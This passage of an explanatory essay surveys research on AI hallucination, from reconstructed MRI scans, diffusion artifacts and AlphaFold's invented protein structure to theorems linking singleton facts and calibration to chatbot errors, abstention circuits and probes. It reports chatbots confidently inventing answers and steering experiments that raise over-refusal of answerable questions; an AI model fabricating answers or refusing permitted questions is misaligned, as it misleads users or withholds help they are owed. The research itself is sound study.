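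Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration applied this test to 196 patches from four children's brain scans. They flagged 1.0% of patches when the images came from full measurements and 21.9% when a U-Net had reconstructed them from a third of the measurements. An older method with a hand-written rule favoring smooth areas did about as badly, at 21.4%, so the problem isn't confined to neural networks. The U-Net was trained on adult brains, which probably made its result worse.

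These errors barely affect the usual measures of image quality. On SSIM, a similarity score with a maximum of 1, the U-Net's images scored 0.93 and the fully measured ones 0.96. The score averages over the whole image, and an invented fold of tissue may occupy only a tiny part of it.

Some flagged patches contain no invented detail, because the test used by Kc and colleagues counts blurred, lost and distorted detail together with added detail. The test also flagged 30.6% of patches when they set the missing measurements to zero and added up the remaining stripes. This is the pseudoinverse again, which by Bhadra's definition produces no hallucinations in the null space. Counting all these errors is sensible because any of them can mislead a radiologist, but it means the 21.9% is not a rate of fabrication. The test also missed some errors, including some that Bhadra's maps missed.

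A developer can run a test like this before releasing a product, but a patient who has had a fast scan has no fully measured scan to compare it with. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a program for reconstructing accelerated scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts. In two patients, artifacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions.

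Iagaru and colleagues also prove that some of these errors are unavoidable. Their result depends on the diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two realistic images that could have produced a given set of measurements, allowing for noise. Suppose a program returns only realistic images that agree with the measurements, and returns nearly the same image every time. Then for any size below half the diameter, there is a possible true image on which the program will invent or lose a detail of that size.

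In the two-pixel example, suppose that the realistic images with a sum of 10 run from (9, 1) to (1, 9). These two are 16 apart if we add up the differences at both pixels. The answer (5, 5) is 8 away from each, and no answer is less than 8 away from both. More training can't lower this limit, but measuring the left pixel separately would remove it. A program could also avoid the theorem by returning several very different images, which would at least show the radiologist that more than one image fits the scan.

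The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how often a program will be wrong. But Iagaru and colleagues found that errors grow with the ambiguity of the measurements. They trained networks to sharpen shrunken pictures of handwritten digits, and left all the 1s, 3s and 4s out of the training set. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits it had never seen. No two pictures in the collection looked exactly the same after shrinking, so each shrunken picture matched only one original. Once they added noise, the same input could have come from different digits, and the networks began to hallucinate.

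A proposed test for real scans needs no reference image. The user takes a detail from another patient's scan, such as a cyst, removes the part that the scanner would have measured, and pastes the rest into the reconstruction. If the result still looks like a cyst, the scan cannot show whether the patient has one. If it no longer looks like a cyst, the scanner would have detected a real one, and the reconstruction can be trusted on whether the patient has it.

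Iagaru and colleagues tried this on brain scans with eightfold acceleration. They pasted in a cyst of the pineal gland, added blood vessels to one scan and removed them from another. The altered images looked realistic, but the alterations disappeared when a U-Net reconstructed the images from simulated measurements. A real cyst could have disappeared in the same way. The result was less clear for a mass taken from another scan, because part of it would have shown up in the measurements and the rest looked quite different from the original.

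The test works only for errors that someone thinks to check for. Iagaru and colleagues tried to automate it by searching more than 16,500 brain images for pairs that differ visibly but have nearly the same measurements. They found no pair close enough and concluded that automatic search fails on this collection. Faster scans collect less data, and *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) notes that this makes hallucinations more likely.

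### How image generators produce new pictures

Unlike a program that reconstructs a scan, an image generator has no one true image to match, because people use it to make pictures that don't exist yet. Most current generators are diffusion models. During training, the developers add random noise to pictures in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo the steps. To generate a picture, the network starts with pure noise and gradually removes it.

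At each step the network estimates the score, the direction in which every pixel should change to make the noisy picture more probable. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a known puzzle about this procedure. For a finite training set, the best possible score at a pixel is

Σ_i w_i · (a·p_i − c) / (1 − a²)

Here c is the pixel's current value and p_i is its value in training picture i. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how far the noising process has faded the original picture at that stage. The weight w_i is the probability that the current noisy picture started out as training picture i. Every training picture pulls the sample towards itself, more strongly as the sample gets closer. The pull of one picture soon outweighs the others and the output is an exact copy of it, so a network that learned its task perfectly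 could only reproduce its training set.

Kamb and Ganguli attribute new pictures to two restrictions on convolutional networks, a standard design for images. The network calculates each pixel's change from a small surrounding patch, and it applies the same rule everywhere. Under these restrictions the best possible score has the same form, except that the weights compare patches instead of whole pictures, and the patches can come from any position in any training picture. One region may be drawn towards the corner of one photograph while a distant region is drawn towards the middle of another. The new picture is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally, and the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially.

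In this theory, extra limbs have the same cause. Whether an arm belongs in a given place depends on how many arms the rest of the figure has, but late in generation each patch is too small to include the rest of the figure. Each part of the picture can therefore match its surroundings even if the figure has three arms.

The evidence for this theory is unusually strong for an account of what a neural network does. Kamb and Ganguli used the theory to calculate outputs directly from the training pictures, adjusting only the patch size at each stage, and compared them picture by picture with the outputs of trained networks. On four sets of small pictures, showing digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects, the median r² for the best-predicted networks was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match.

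The fit was weaker for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other; their median r² was about 0.77. Kamb and Ganguli think attention assembles the patches into coherent objects. Many large generators use attention, so the patch theory probably explains only part of their behaviour. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on the patch theory and describes it as a potential mechanism.

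### Samples that fall between the training examples

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) traced impossible outputs to interpolation between clusters of training data in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples from it. Some samples fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. These samples became rarer when the model had more training data. Fewer samples also fell between the second and third clusters when the researchers moved the third from 3 to 4. In a two-dimensional test with 25 clusters in a grid, stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

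Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation. A mode is a region where the data are concentrated. Halfway between two clusters, the correct score changes abruptly from pointing at one to pointing at the other. The network learns a smoothed version of this jump, so it pulls some samples too weakly toward either cluster and they stay in the middle. When the researchers replaced the network's score with the correct one, the stray samples disappeared, which is good evidence for the explanation in this simple case.

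Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on pictures containing at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the pictures it generated contained the same shape twice. Similarly, a model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with six to eight fingers. Interpolation is a less certain explanation here, because a picture with two squares is not obviously halfway between two pictures with one square each. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation takes place in the network's internal representation. The patch theory could also explain these errors, since a small patch doesn't show whether there is already a square elsewhere. Smoothing and locality may both contribute.

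The experiments also led to a test for bad samples. At every step, a diffusion model implicitly predicts the finished picture. For ordinary samples this prediction settles before the end, but for many of the bad ones it keeps changing. Aithal and colleagues measured the prediction's variance over a range of steps and discarded samples whose variance was above a cutoff.

| Training data | Bad samples removed | Good samples kept |
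|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

How useful the test is at these rates depends on how common bad samples are. If 5% of 7,500 pictures of shapes are bad, the test removes about 356 of the 375 bad ones, and also about 356 good ones. The share of bad pictures falls from 5% to about 0.3%, but half of the discarded pictures are good. That loss matters little when a generator can make more. For the hands, the researchers labelled about 130 images themselves, 40 of them as bad. At the reported rates, roughly 79 images would pass, including about 8 bad ones.

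The test needs no outside information, much like checking whether a language model gives the same answer twice. It can detect only errors that leave the model's prediction unstable, so it would miss a six-fingered hand if the prediction settled early.

### Invented order in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins fold into a definite shape. Some stretches, called intrinsically disordered regions, have no fixed shape and keep moving. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, predicts the position of every atom in a protein with a diffusion model. A disordered region has no single correct set of positions, but the program still has to output one.

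The review article *AlphaFold 3* explains that the diffusion model has learned to turn disorder into order by removing noise, so it can treat real disorder in a molecule as more noise to remove. It may then produce a neat helix where the real protein has a loose, moving strand. AlphaFold 2, which did not use diffusion, usually drew disordered regions as long loops stretching away from the folded parts. *Unlocking the secrets of SARS-CoV-2 nsp3* compares these loops to barbed wire. They don't show disorder accurately either, but they are hard to mistake for a fold.

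AlphaFold 3's developers tried to reduce invented structure in disordered regions by adding predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes, to the new model's training data, according to *From structure prediction to ligand–target recognition*. These predictions show disordered regions as extended strands, and AlphaFold 3 learned to draw them the same way. *Spliceosomal Sm core assembly* says the developers reported that this strongly reduced the invented structure. The strand works rather like the "unsupported" token that Wong proposed for language models, because it gives the model something to output where there is no structure to predict. All three of these articles on AlphaFold 3 still list invented structure among its limitations.

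AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. Invented regions in AlphaFold 3 often score well below 50, so a user who checks the score will probably notice them. The *AlphaFold 3* review warns that researchers may still be misled, because the false structures no longer look odd, as they did in AlphaFold 2.

Evidence from AlphaFold 2 suggests that such scores are useful but miss some errors. *AlphaFold prediction of structural ensembles of disordered proteins* cites findings that AlphaFold identifies disorder as well as the best specialised programs. But *Fold or flop* examined 273 proteins with experimentally confirmed disordered regions and found that, in some groups, AlphaFold 2 had assigned a regular structure to as many as 80% of the disordered amino acids. Most of the false structures were long helices, and the standard quality scores could not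 distinguish them from real ones. The 80% figure can't be assumed to hold for AlphaFold 3, which builds its structures differently.

Some confident predictions are not clearly inventions. *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design* reports that AlphaFold 2 was overconfident about thousands of disordered regions that fold when they bind to another molecule or undergo a chemical change. A predicted fold for such a region could be wrong for the protein on its own but roughly right once the protein has bound its partner.

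## Facts that no pattern can supply

A model can guess which language someone speaks from where they live, but almost no information about a stranger would help it guess their birthday. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts like birthdays arbitrary. Their own example is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Far more sentences of this form are false than true, and training on what other people had for lunch would not help a model tell which are true.

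Spelling, grammar and arithmetic follow rules. A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523, even if the two never appear together in its training data. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts like this one. A model can also learn what a man has for lunch if he eats the same sandwich in the same place every day, so Kalai and Vempala leave people like him out of their analysis.

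Some wrong answers about small details don't involve arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The spelling of the word settles the answer, but the model had trouble because it processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D. Reasoning could not have given it the birthday of someone its training data never mention.

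### Using a language model as a judge

In their September 2025 preprint and April 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues prove that models must make errors on arbitrary facts if their probabilities match the training text closely enough. They prove this by comparing the task of producing valid text with the task of recognising it.

In the recognition task, called Is-It-Valid, a learner sees many examples labelled as valid or as errors, then has to label new ones. Half of the examples are valid texts, such as "There are 2 D's in LADDER", and the other half are errors picked at random, such as a misspelled greeting or a wrong birthday. "I don't know Zdan's birthday" counts as valid.

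The theorem uses these symbols:

- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the probability distribution that the training texts come from. Kalai and colleagues assume that it contains no errors, so p(E) = 0.
- p̂ is the model's own distribution over texts, and err = p̂(E) is the share of its output that contains an error.
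- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model labels wrongly.
- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

A language model doesn't label anything, but it does give every text a probability. Kalai and colleagues turn it into a classifier by counting a text x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. If a model produced nothing but errors and chose evenly among them, each would get a probability of exactly 1/|E|. The theorem, which holds for any language model, is

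err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

One way the classifier can go wrong is by accepting an error, which means that the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. In the test, the same error has a probability of only 1/(2|E|), because errors make up half of the examples and are all equally likely. So if the classifier accepts an error, the model produces that error with more than twice its probability in the test.

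The classifier can also reject a valid text because the model gives it a probability at or below the cutoff. Suppose 40% of real text falls below the cutoff. These texts make up 20% of the test, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. If the model is well calibrated, about 40% of its own output also falls below the cutoff. Very little of that output can be valid, since there are only |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so the model's error rate is again about twice the classifier's. The formula subtracts two terms to allow for the few valid texts and for imperfect calibration.

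A single birthday illustrates the formula. If we ignore abstention, there is one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It labels all the errors correctly and all the valid examples wrongly, which makes err_iiv 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

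The formula is useless for a true-or-false question, because |V|/|E| is 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with one right answer and apply it to trigram models, the dominant design in the 1980s and 1990s. These models predicted each word from the two before it, so a trigram model receives the same input, "out of", whether the sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of". If the only options are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time. The training data contain all the information needed to choose correctly, but the model is too simple to use it.

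### Two models that make no errors

The theorem has to be compatible with models that never err, and δ is what makes it so. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the cutoff. Then

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

which is the difference between how often the model produces texts from T and how often they occur in real text. Anyone with access to the probabilities can estimate it by checking what fraction of the training texts lie above the cutoff, then doing the same for texts the model has generated. A model could have a δ of zero without having learned anything, by giving every plausible text the same probability.

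The earlier argument that pretraining pushes a model towards calibration becomes exact with δ. The size of δ is the slope of the loss as the probabilities in T are scaled up or down, so it should be zero at a minimum of the loss.

A perfect model has p̂ = p. It gives every error a probability of zero, so the classifier rejects all of them, and δ is zero because the two distributions are the same. The classifier may still reject some rare valid texts, but they add at most |V|/|E|, which the formula then subtracts. The bound is therefore zero or less, consistent with a model that makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that matching the distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of training data.

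Suppose a model answers every question with "I don't know", and that answer counts as valid. Suppose also that real texts about a certain person give the birthday 80% of the time and "I don't know" the other 20%. The model puts all its probability on an answer that real texts give 20% of the time, so δ is 0.8. Its classifier rejects the true date, which makes up 80% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.4. Because the model is so badly calibrated, the bound is slightly below zero (2 × 0.4 − 2/364 − 0.8), which is consistent with the model making no errors.

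When nobody could learn a set of facts from the data, a model can do little better than chance at telling true statements about them from false ones, so its error rate on that task (err_iiv) is close to 1/2. Either the rate at which it generates false statements (err) or its miscalibration (δ) then has to be large. Pretraining pushes δ down, so err tends to be large.

### Estimating how much is missing

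To predict how often a model will err, we need to know how often it will face a question its training data don't answer. This is the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source isn't in the data. The mathematician Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the data already collected, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

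Removing one sentence from the training data removes the fact it states only if that fact is a singleton, because otherwise another sentence still states it. The share of singletons is therefore the share of sentences whose facts would have been new to a model trained on all the others.

The algebra agrees. If fact i has probability qᵢ, it has a chance of N·qᵢ·(1 − qᵢ)^(N−1) of occurring exactly once in N sentences. Adding this up over all facts and dividing by N gives an expected singleton share of

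Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(N−1)

which is also the expected missing mass after N − 1 sentences. The expected missing mass after all N sentences is lower by at most 1/N.

Suppose a model's training data include ten sentences about birthdays. Four are about A, three about B, and one each about C, D and E. Three of the ten sentences are about people who appear only once, so we estimate a 30% chance that an eleventh sentence from the same source would be about someone other than these five people.

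With ten sentences this estimate is hardly more than a guess. If the sentence about C had been a second one about D, only E would be a singleton and the estimate would drop to 1/10. The guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use says that with 95% confidence the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42·√(ln 80 / N)

of the true missing mass. For N = 10 this comes to about 1.7, which is worthless for a quantity that has to lie between 0 and 1. For ten thousand sentences it is about 0.05, and for a million about 0.005.

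### From singletons to hallucinations

The last step is to show that a calibrated model gets the missing facts wrong. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, we can treat the true date as if it were picked at random after training. If the classifier accepts 100 of the 365 dates, it rejects the true date with a probability of 265/365 and accepts, on average, 100/365 of the false ones. These two error rates add up to one, and each counts for half of the Is-It-Valid test, so the classifier is wrong half the time. The result is the same if it accepts 10 dates or 300.

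So for missing facts 2·err_iiv is about 1, and over all questions it is at least about the missing mass, which the singletons estimate. Putting this into the first theorem gives the singleton result. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.

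Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary omits corrections that are small only for very large training sets. For a well-calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million. For the ten sentences above, the correction for sample size alone is more than 15, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

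The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not people. C, D and E are three of the five people in the ten sentences, but the rate is 3/10, not 3/5. The theorem does not imply that the model will get C, D and E wrong, since it can memorise their birthdays perfectly. They matter because their number indicates how many other people are missing from the data.

A matching result shows that a calibrated model needn't do much worse than this. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that memorises every answer in its training data. For a person whose answer isn't there, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response would appear in real texts about them, and otherwise picks a date at random. This program is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is no higher than the singleton rate, apart from a correction for sample size.

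The same program shows why adding "I don't know" to the training data is not enough. People write that they don't know a birthday when they themselves don't know it. A calibrated model copies how often they write this, but that frequency is unrelated to what the model has seen. If everyone who writes about a certain man knows his birthday, a model trained to predict what people write will name a date, even if none of their text about him was in its training data.

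### What the setting assumes

The singleton result assumes an idealised world. Every question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way. That answer is picked at random, with every option equally likely, and independently of the answers to other questions. The training texts contain no mistakes, although they may include abstentions. They are independent samples from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.

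Real birthdays come close to this, though twins share theirs. The last assumption is less realistic. The ten sentences suggest an error rate of about 30% only if four in ten of users' questions are about A, matching A's share of the training data. If users mostly ask about obscure people, the model will be wrong much more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that dropping their assumptions would generally increase the model's errors. That seems right for errors in the training data and for unfamiliar questions, but patterns in the answers would help the model guess correctly, as they did with Raul's French.

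The singleton rate depends on the kind of fact. For country capitals it is practically zero, because every capital appears many times, and models rarely get them wrong. But a person's dates of birth and death may appear only in a single obituary, and the minutes of a town meeting may be the only record of what happened there. Kalai and Vempala add that in many collections, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. In that case, more training data would not lower the singleton rate.

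The theory is less good at explaining invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. A court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited cases a model had made up. Writers, universities and indexes repeat the titles of published work all over the web, so few titles should be singletons. The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so a higher rate doesn't contradict it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models make these errors because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. This is plausible, but it means that the singleton rate explains little about these errors.

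More seriously, the bound is useful only when δ is small. Post-training usually makes a model less well calibrated, and if δ reaches 0.3, a singleton rate of 30% no longer implies any errors. The theorem therefore can't explain why a finished chatbot still invents birthdays. Kalai and colleagues attribute that to how developers score their models.

They acknowledge other simplifications. The analysis counts a biography with one false detail as an error, the same as a biography with ten. It also ignores hedged answers, as well as questions whose meaning depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. They say a study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

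### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers claim to prove that no language model can avoid hallucinating. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue from the theory of computation. They treat the truth as a computable function that gives the right output for every input, and they define hallucination as any difference between the model's output and this function's. No model can learn all computable functions, so they conclude that any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

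*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the claim. There is a single ground truth, with at least one acceptable output for every input, that every language model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs, whatever its architecture, training method or training data.

Such a ground truth could be built from an endless list in which every possible program appears infinitely often. For the first input, whatever the first program prints counts as unacceptable, and something else counts as acceptable. The same rule applies to the second input and the second program, and so on. Every program then fails on infinitely many inputs. But the construction gives no reason to think that anyone would want to ask those questions. Infinitely many inputs can also have a tiny total probability, for example if all of them are enormously long. The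 second half of the paper's title makes the corresponding claim that hallucinations can be statistically negligible.

The theorem covers every program on the list, including the one that always prints "I don't know", so that output must be unacceptable for infinitely many inputs. Xu and colleagues' definition, taken literally, has the same consequence, because "I don't know" disagrees with any function that gives a real answer. Most people would say that such a program has failed to answer, and would not call this a hallucination.

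Kalai and Vempala's proof covers calibrated models that write without a prompt. It assumes that the world doesn't change and that the training documents are independent, contain no errors and state at most one arbitrary fact each. It also assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones and that, after training, every statement missing from the data is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, there is at least a 99% probability that the hallucination rate is no lower than the share of singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data), minus the miscalibration and two corrections that are usually small. If half of all posts about people's lunches state a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will make up at least about half of the lunches it writes about.

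Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Developers can reduce it in post-training, but doing so makes the model less well calibrated. Under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", Kalai and colleagues use their example of the abstaining program with a database and a calculator to respond to Xu and colleagues, among others.

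Even a base model could be part of a system that avoids these errors. Equal probabilities for all 365 dates show that the model has no information about which is correct. A small program could read the probabilities and print "I don't know" unless one date had, say, a probability above one half. The combined system would predict text badly, because people who write about birthdays name dates, but it would no longer invent this birthday.

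The theorems and the reply don't contradict each other. Xu and colleagues write about general problem solvers, and a database with a calculator isn't one. Kalai and Vempala write about models that predict text well, and a system that keeps saying "I don't know" predicts it poorly. The theorems don't make it inevitable that a chatbot will state a false birthday, but no design can supply the right date when the training data don't contain it and the system has nowhere to look it up.

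### Models that say something new

Giving up calibration is not sufficient to avoid hallucination, according to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. They keep most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions but drop the requirement that the model be calibrated. A model innovates, in their terminology, if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data are all true. Das and Srivastava prove that the converse is almost always true as well. If the source contains at most K true statements and there are |U| statements that the training data lack, a model that innovates also hallucinates with a probability of at least

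1 − K/|U|

With a thousand true statements and a million unseen ones, that is 99.9%. For the same numbers, another of their bounds implies a probability of at least 99% that at least 90% of the model's new output is false. The model can spread its probability over many new statements, nearly all of which are false, or concentrate it on a few that it has no way to choose well. Within this framework, a model can be sure of avoiding hallucination only if it never says anything new.

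The result depends heavily on assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but it would make "Raul speaks Marathi" as likely as "Raul speaks French" even after a model has learned that Raul lives in Paris. It would also rule out discovering that City 50337 is Paris. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework does not define truth by meaning. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training data could produce it, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

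Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very simple models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews, then judged the output themselves, along with four language models. The more often a model wrote something that wasn't in the training data, the more often the judges marked its output as a hallucination. But the judges only had to decide whether a text could be a review, so the experiment didn't measure how often a chatbot gets a fact wrong. Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

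Other theorists get a more hopeful result by assuming that the truth has some structure. Das and Srivastava cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in which a program sees only valid strings from an unknown language and is never told when it makes a mistake. The program can still reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid, but its output may be less varied as a result. According to Kalai and colleagues, later work found that for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to cover everything that is valid.

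All these results concern models that get no information about whether a particular new statement is true. Das and Srivastava suggest that with such feedback, developers may be able to reduce hallucination even in a model that keeps producing new statements.

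## Why models answer instead of saying they do not know

A model that can't supply a fact can still avoid a false answer by saying so. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know or asked where the abbreviation came from.

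Scott Alexander argues in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* that the interesting question is why models sometimes don't hallucinate. He says a model hallucinates all the time at first, and companies use post-training to reduce the rate to a level they find acceptable. This overstates the initial rate, since a base model gets many facts right, but he is right that post-training has to teach a model when to abstain. Researchers have some idea of what this training changes inside the model.

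### Features that mark a name as known

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues examined Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. People can often identify what a feature responds to. Some features were active when the model read the name of a player, film, song or city it had facts about, and others when it read a name it had no facts about.

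These features also influenced the answers. When the researchers strengthened a feature for unknown names, the chat version of the model refused to answer questions about familiar names, and when they strengthened a feature for known names, it made up facts about unfamiliar ones. They had found the features in the base model, which suggests that post-training links refusal to an existing signal of familiarity.

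Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names suppress them. The name Michael Jordan suppresses the default, so the model answers that he plays basketball, but the invented name Michael Batkin leaves it active, and the model replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers switched on the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

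This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a person's name but cannot recall the particular fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Anthropic's explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model could not recall any of his papers. The evidence comes from a few chosen prompts in one model, so it shows how such an error can arise but not how many hallucinations arise this way.

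### Components that favour answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at the same choice in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used questions that have no answer, such as unsolved research problems, or whose answer is missing from the passage supplied with them. Just before a model prints its first token, they compare two scores:

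margin = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an abstention)

The second group contains 17 tokens, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and every other token counts as the start of an answer. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. This matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models carried information about which questions they could not answer. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

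Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so researchers can calculate how much each part contributes to the margin. Nguyen and colleagues found that typically about 5% of the parts were important for the choice. Those that favour answering are mostly in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining tend to come later and are often too weak to reverse the margin.

To test this, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the parts that favour abstaining, then added them to the running total. The table shows how often four of the models answered unanswerable questions after this change.

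| Model | Normal strength | 3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Phi-4 mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 22.5% | 11.9% |

Tripling the outputs removed more than half of Qwen's false answers, but multiplying them by 100 brought all of them back. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, a step that rescales the running total to a standard size before the next layer receives it. Suppose the total is (6, 0) and a part of the model adds (0, 1). At three times the strength, the total is (6, 3), which normalisation turns into about (1.26, 0.63), so both numbers still matter. At 100 times, the result is about (0.08, 1.41), and the next layer receives almost no information except the amplified output.

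Normalisation explains why raising the strength from 100 to 1,000 makes almost no difference, but it doesn't by itself explain why Qwen goes back to answering. For that, we also have to assume that the amplified output can't produce an abstention without the information it has drowned out. The explanation doesn't cover every model, since extreme strength reduced false answers further in the two Gemma models.

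The paper's label for these parts, "abstention-promoting", is also imprecise. The sorting method compares a part's effect on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a part that favours answering in both cases can still receive the label if it does so more strongly on the unanswerable ones. Such parts could help explain why amplification stops working.

Even moderate amplification makes models refuse more answerable questions. Across the ten models, tripling the outputs cut false answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised refusals by about the same amount, from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues got better results by leaving the model unchanged and training a small network to choose between answering and abstaining based on the contributions. The network was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin was, and refused only 12.7% of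 answerable questions.

All of this concerns questions that have no answer. The study did not test questions that have an answer the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

### Reading uncertainty from internal states

The small network is a probe, a classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity. If probes could reliably detect false answers, developers could use them to stop those answers with little computation. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that some of the best published results had a much less interesting explanation than reliable detection.

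ReDeEP is a leading method for detecting answers that don't match the documents a user has supplied. On a collection called RAGTruth, its better version had an AUC of 0.746. AUC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen hallucinated response a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect method would get 1.

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested a rule that did not use the content of the response. RAGTruth contains three kinds of task, and the rule flagged every response to the one that asks the model to turn structured data into prose. This rule scored 0.712. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the responses to this task contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the responses to the other two. The task's prompts use a distinctive data format, which a simple probe could recognise perfectly from the model's internal activity. A detector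 could therefore score well on RAGTruth by recognising the format.

The next test was to train or tune the detectors on RAGTruth and apply them to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The table gives their AUC on both datasets. SAPLMA is an earlier probe designed to tell true statements from false ones.

| Method | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
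| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |

On SQuAD, every method was close to chance. Logistic regression, the simplest of them, had done best on RAGTruth.

The network that Nguyen and colleagues trained generalized better. On two collections it had not seen, it outperformed the margin for all twelve models they tried, by an average of 6.9 percentage points. But they had trained it on three varied collections, and the new ones were similar to those. Its task was also easier, because detecting that a question has no answer is narrower than detecting any kind of hallucination. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend such narrow targets, including whether a model knows a particular name.

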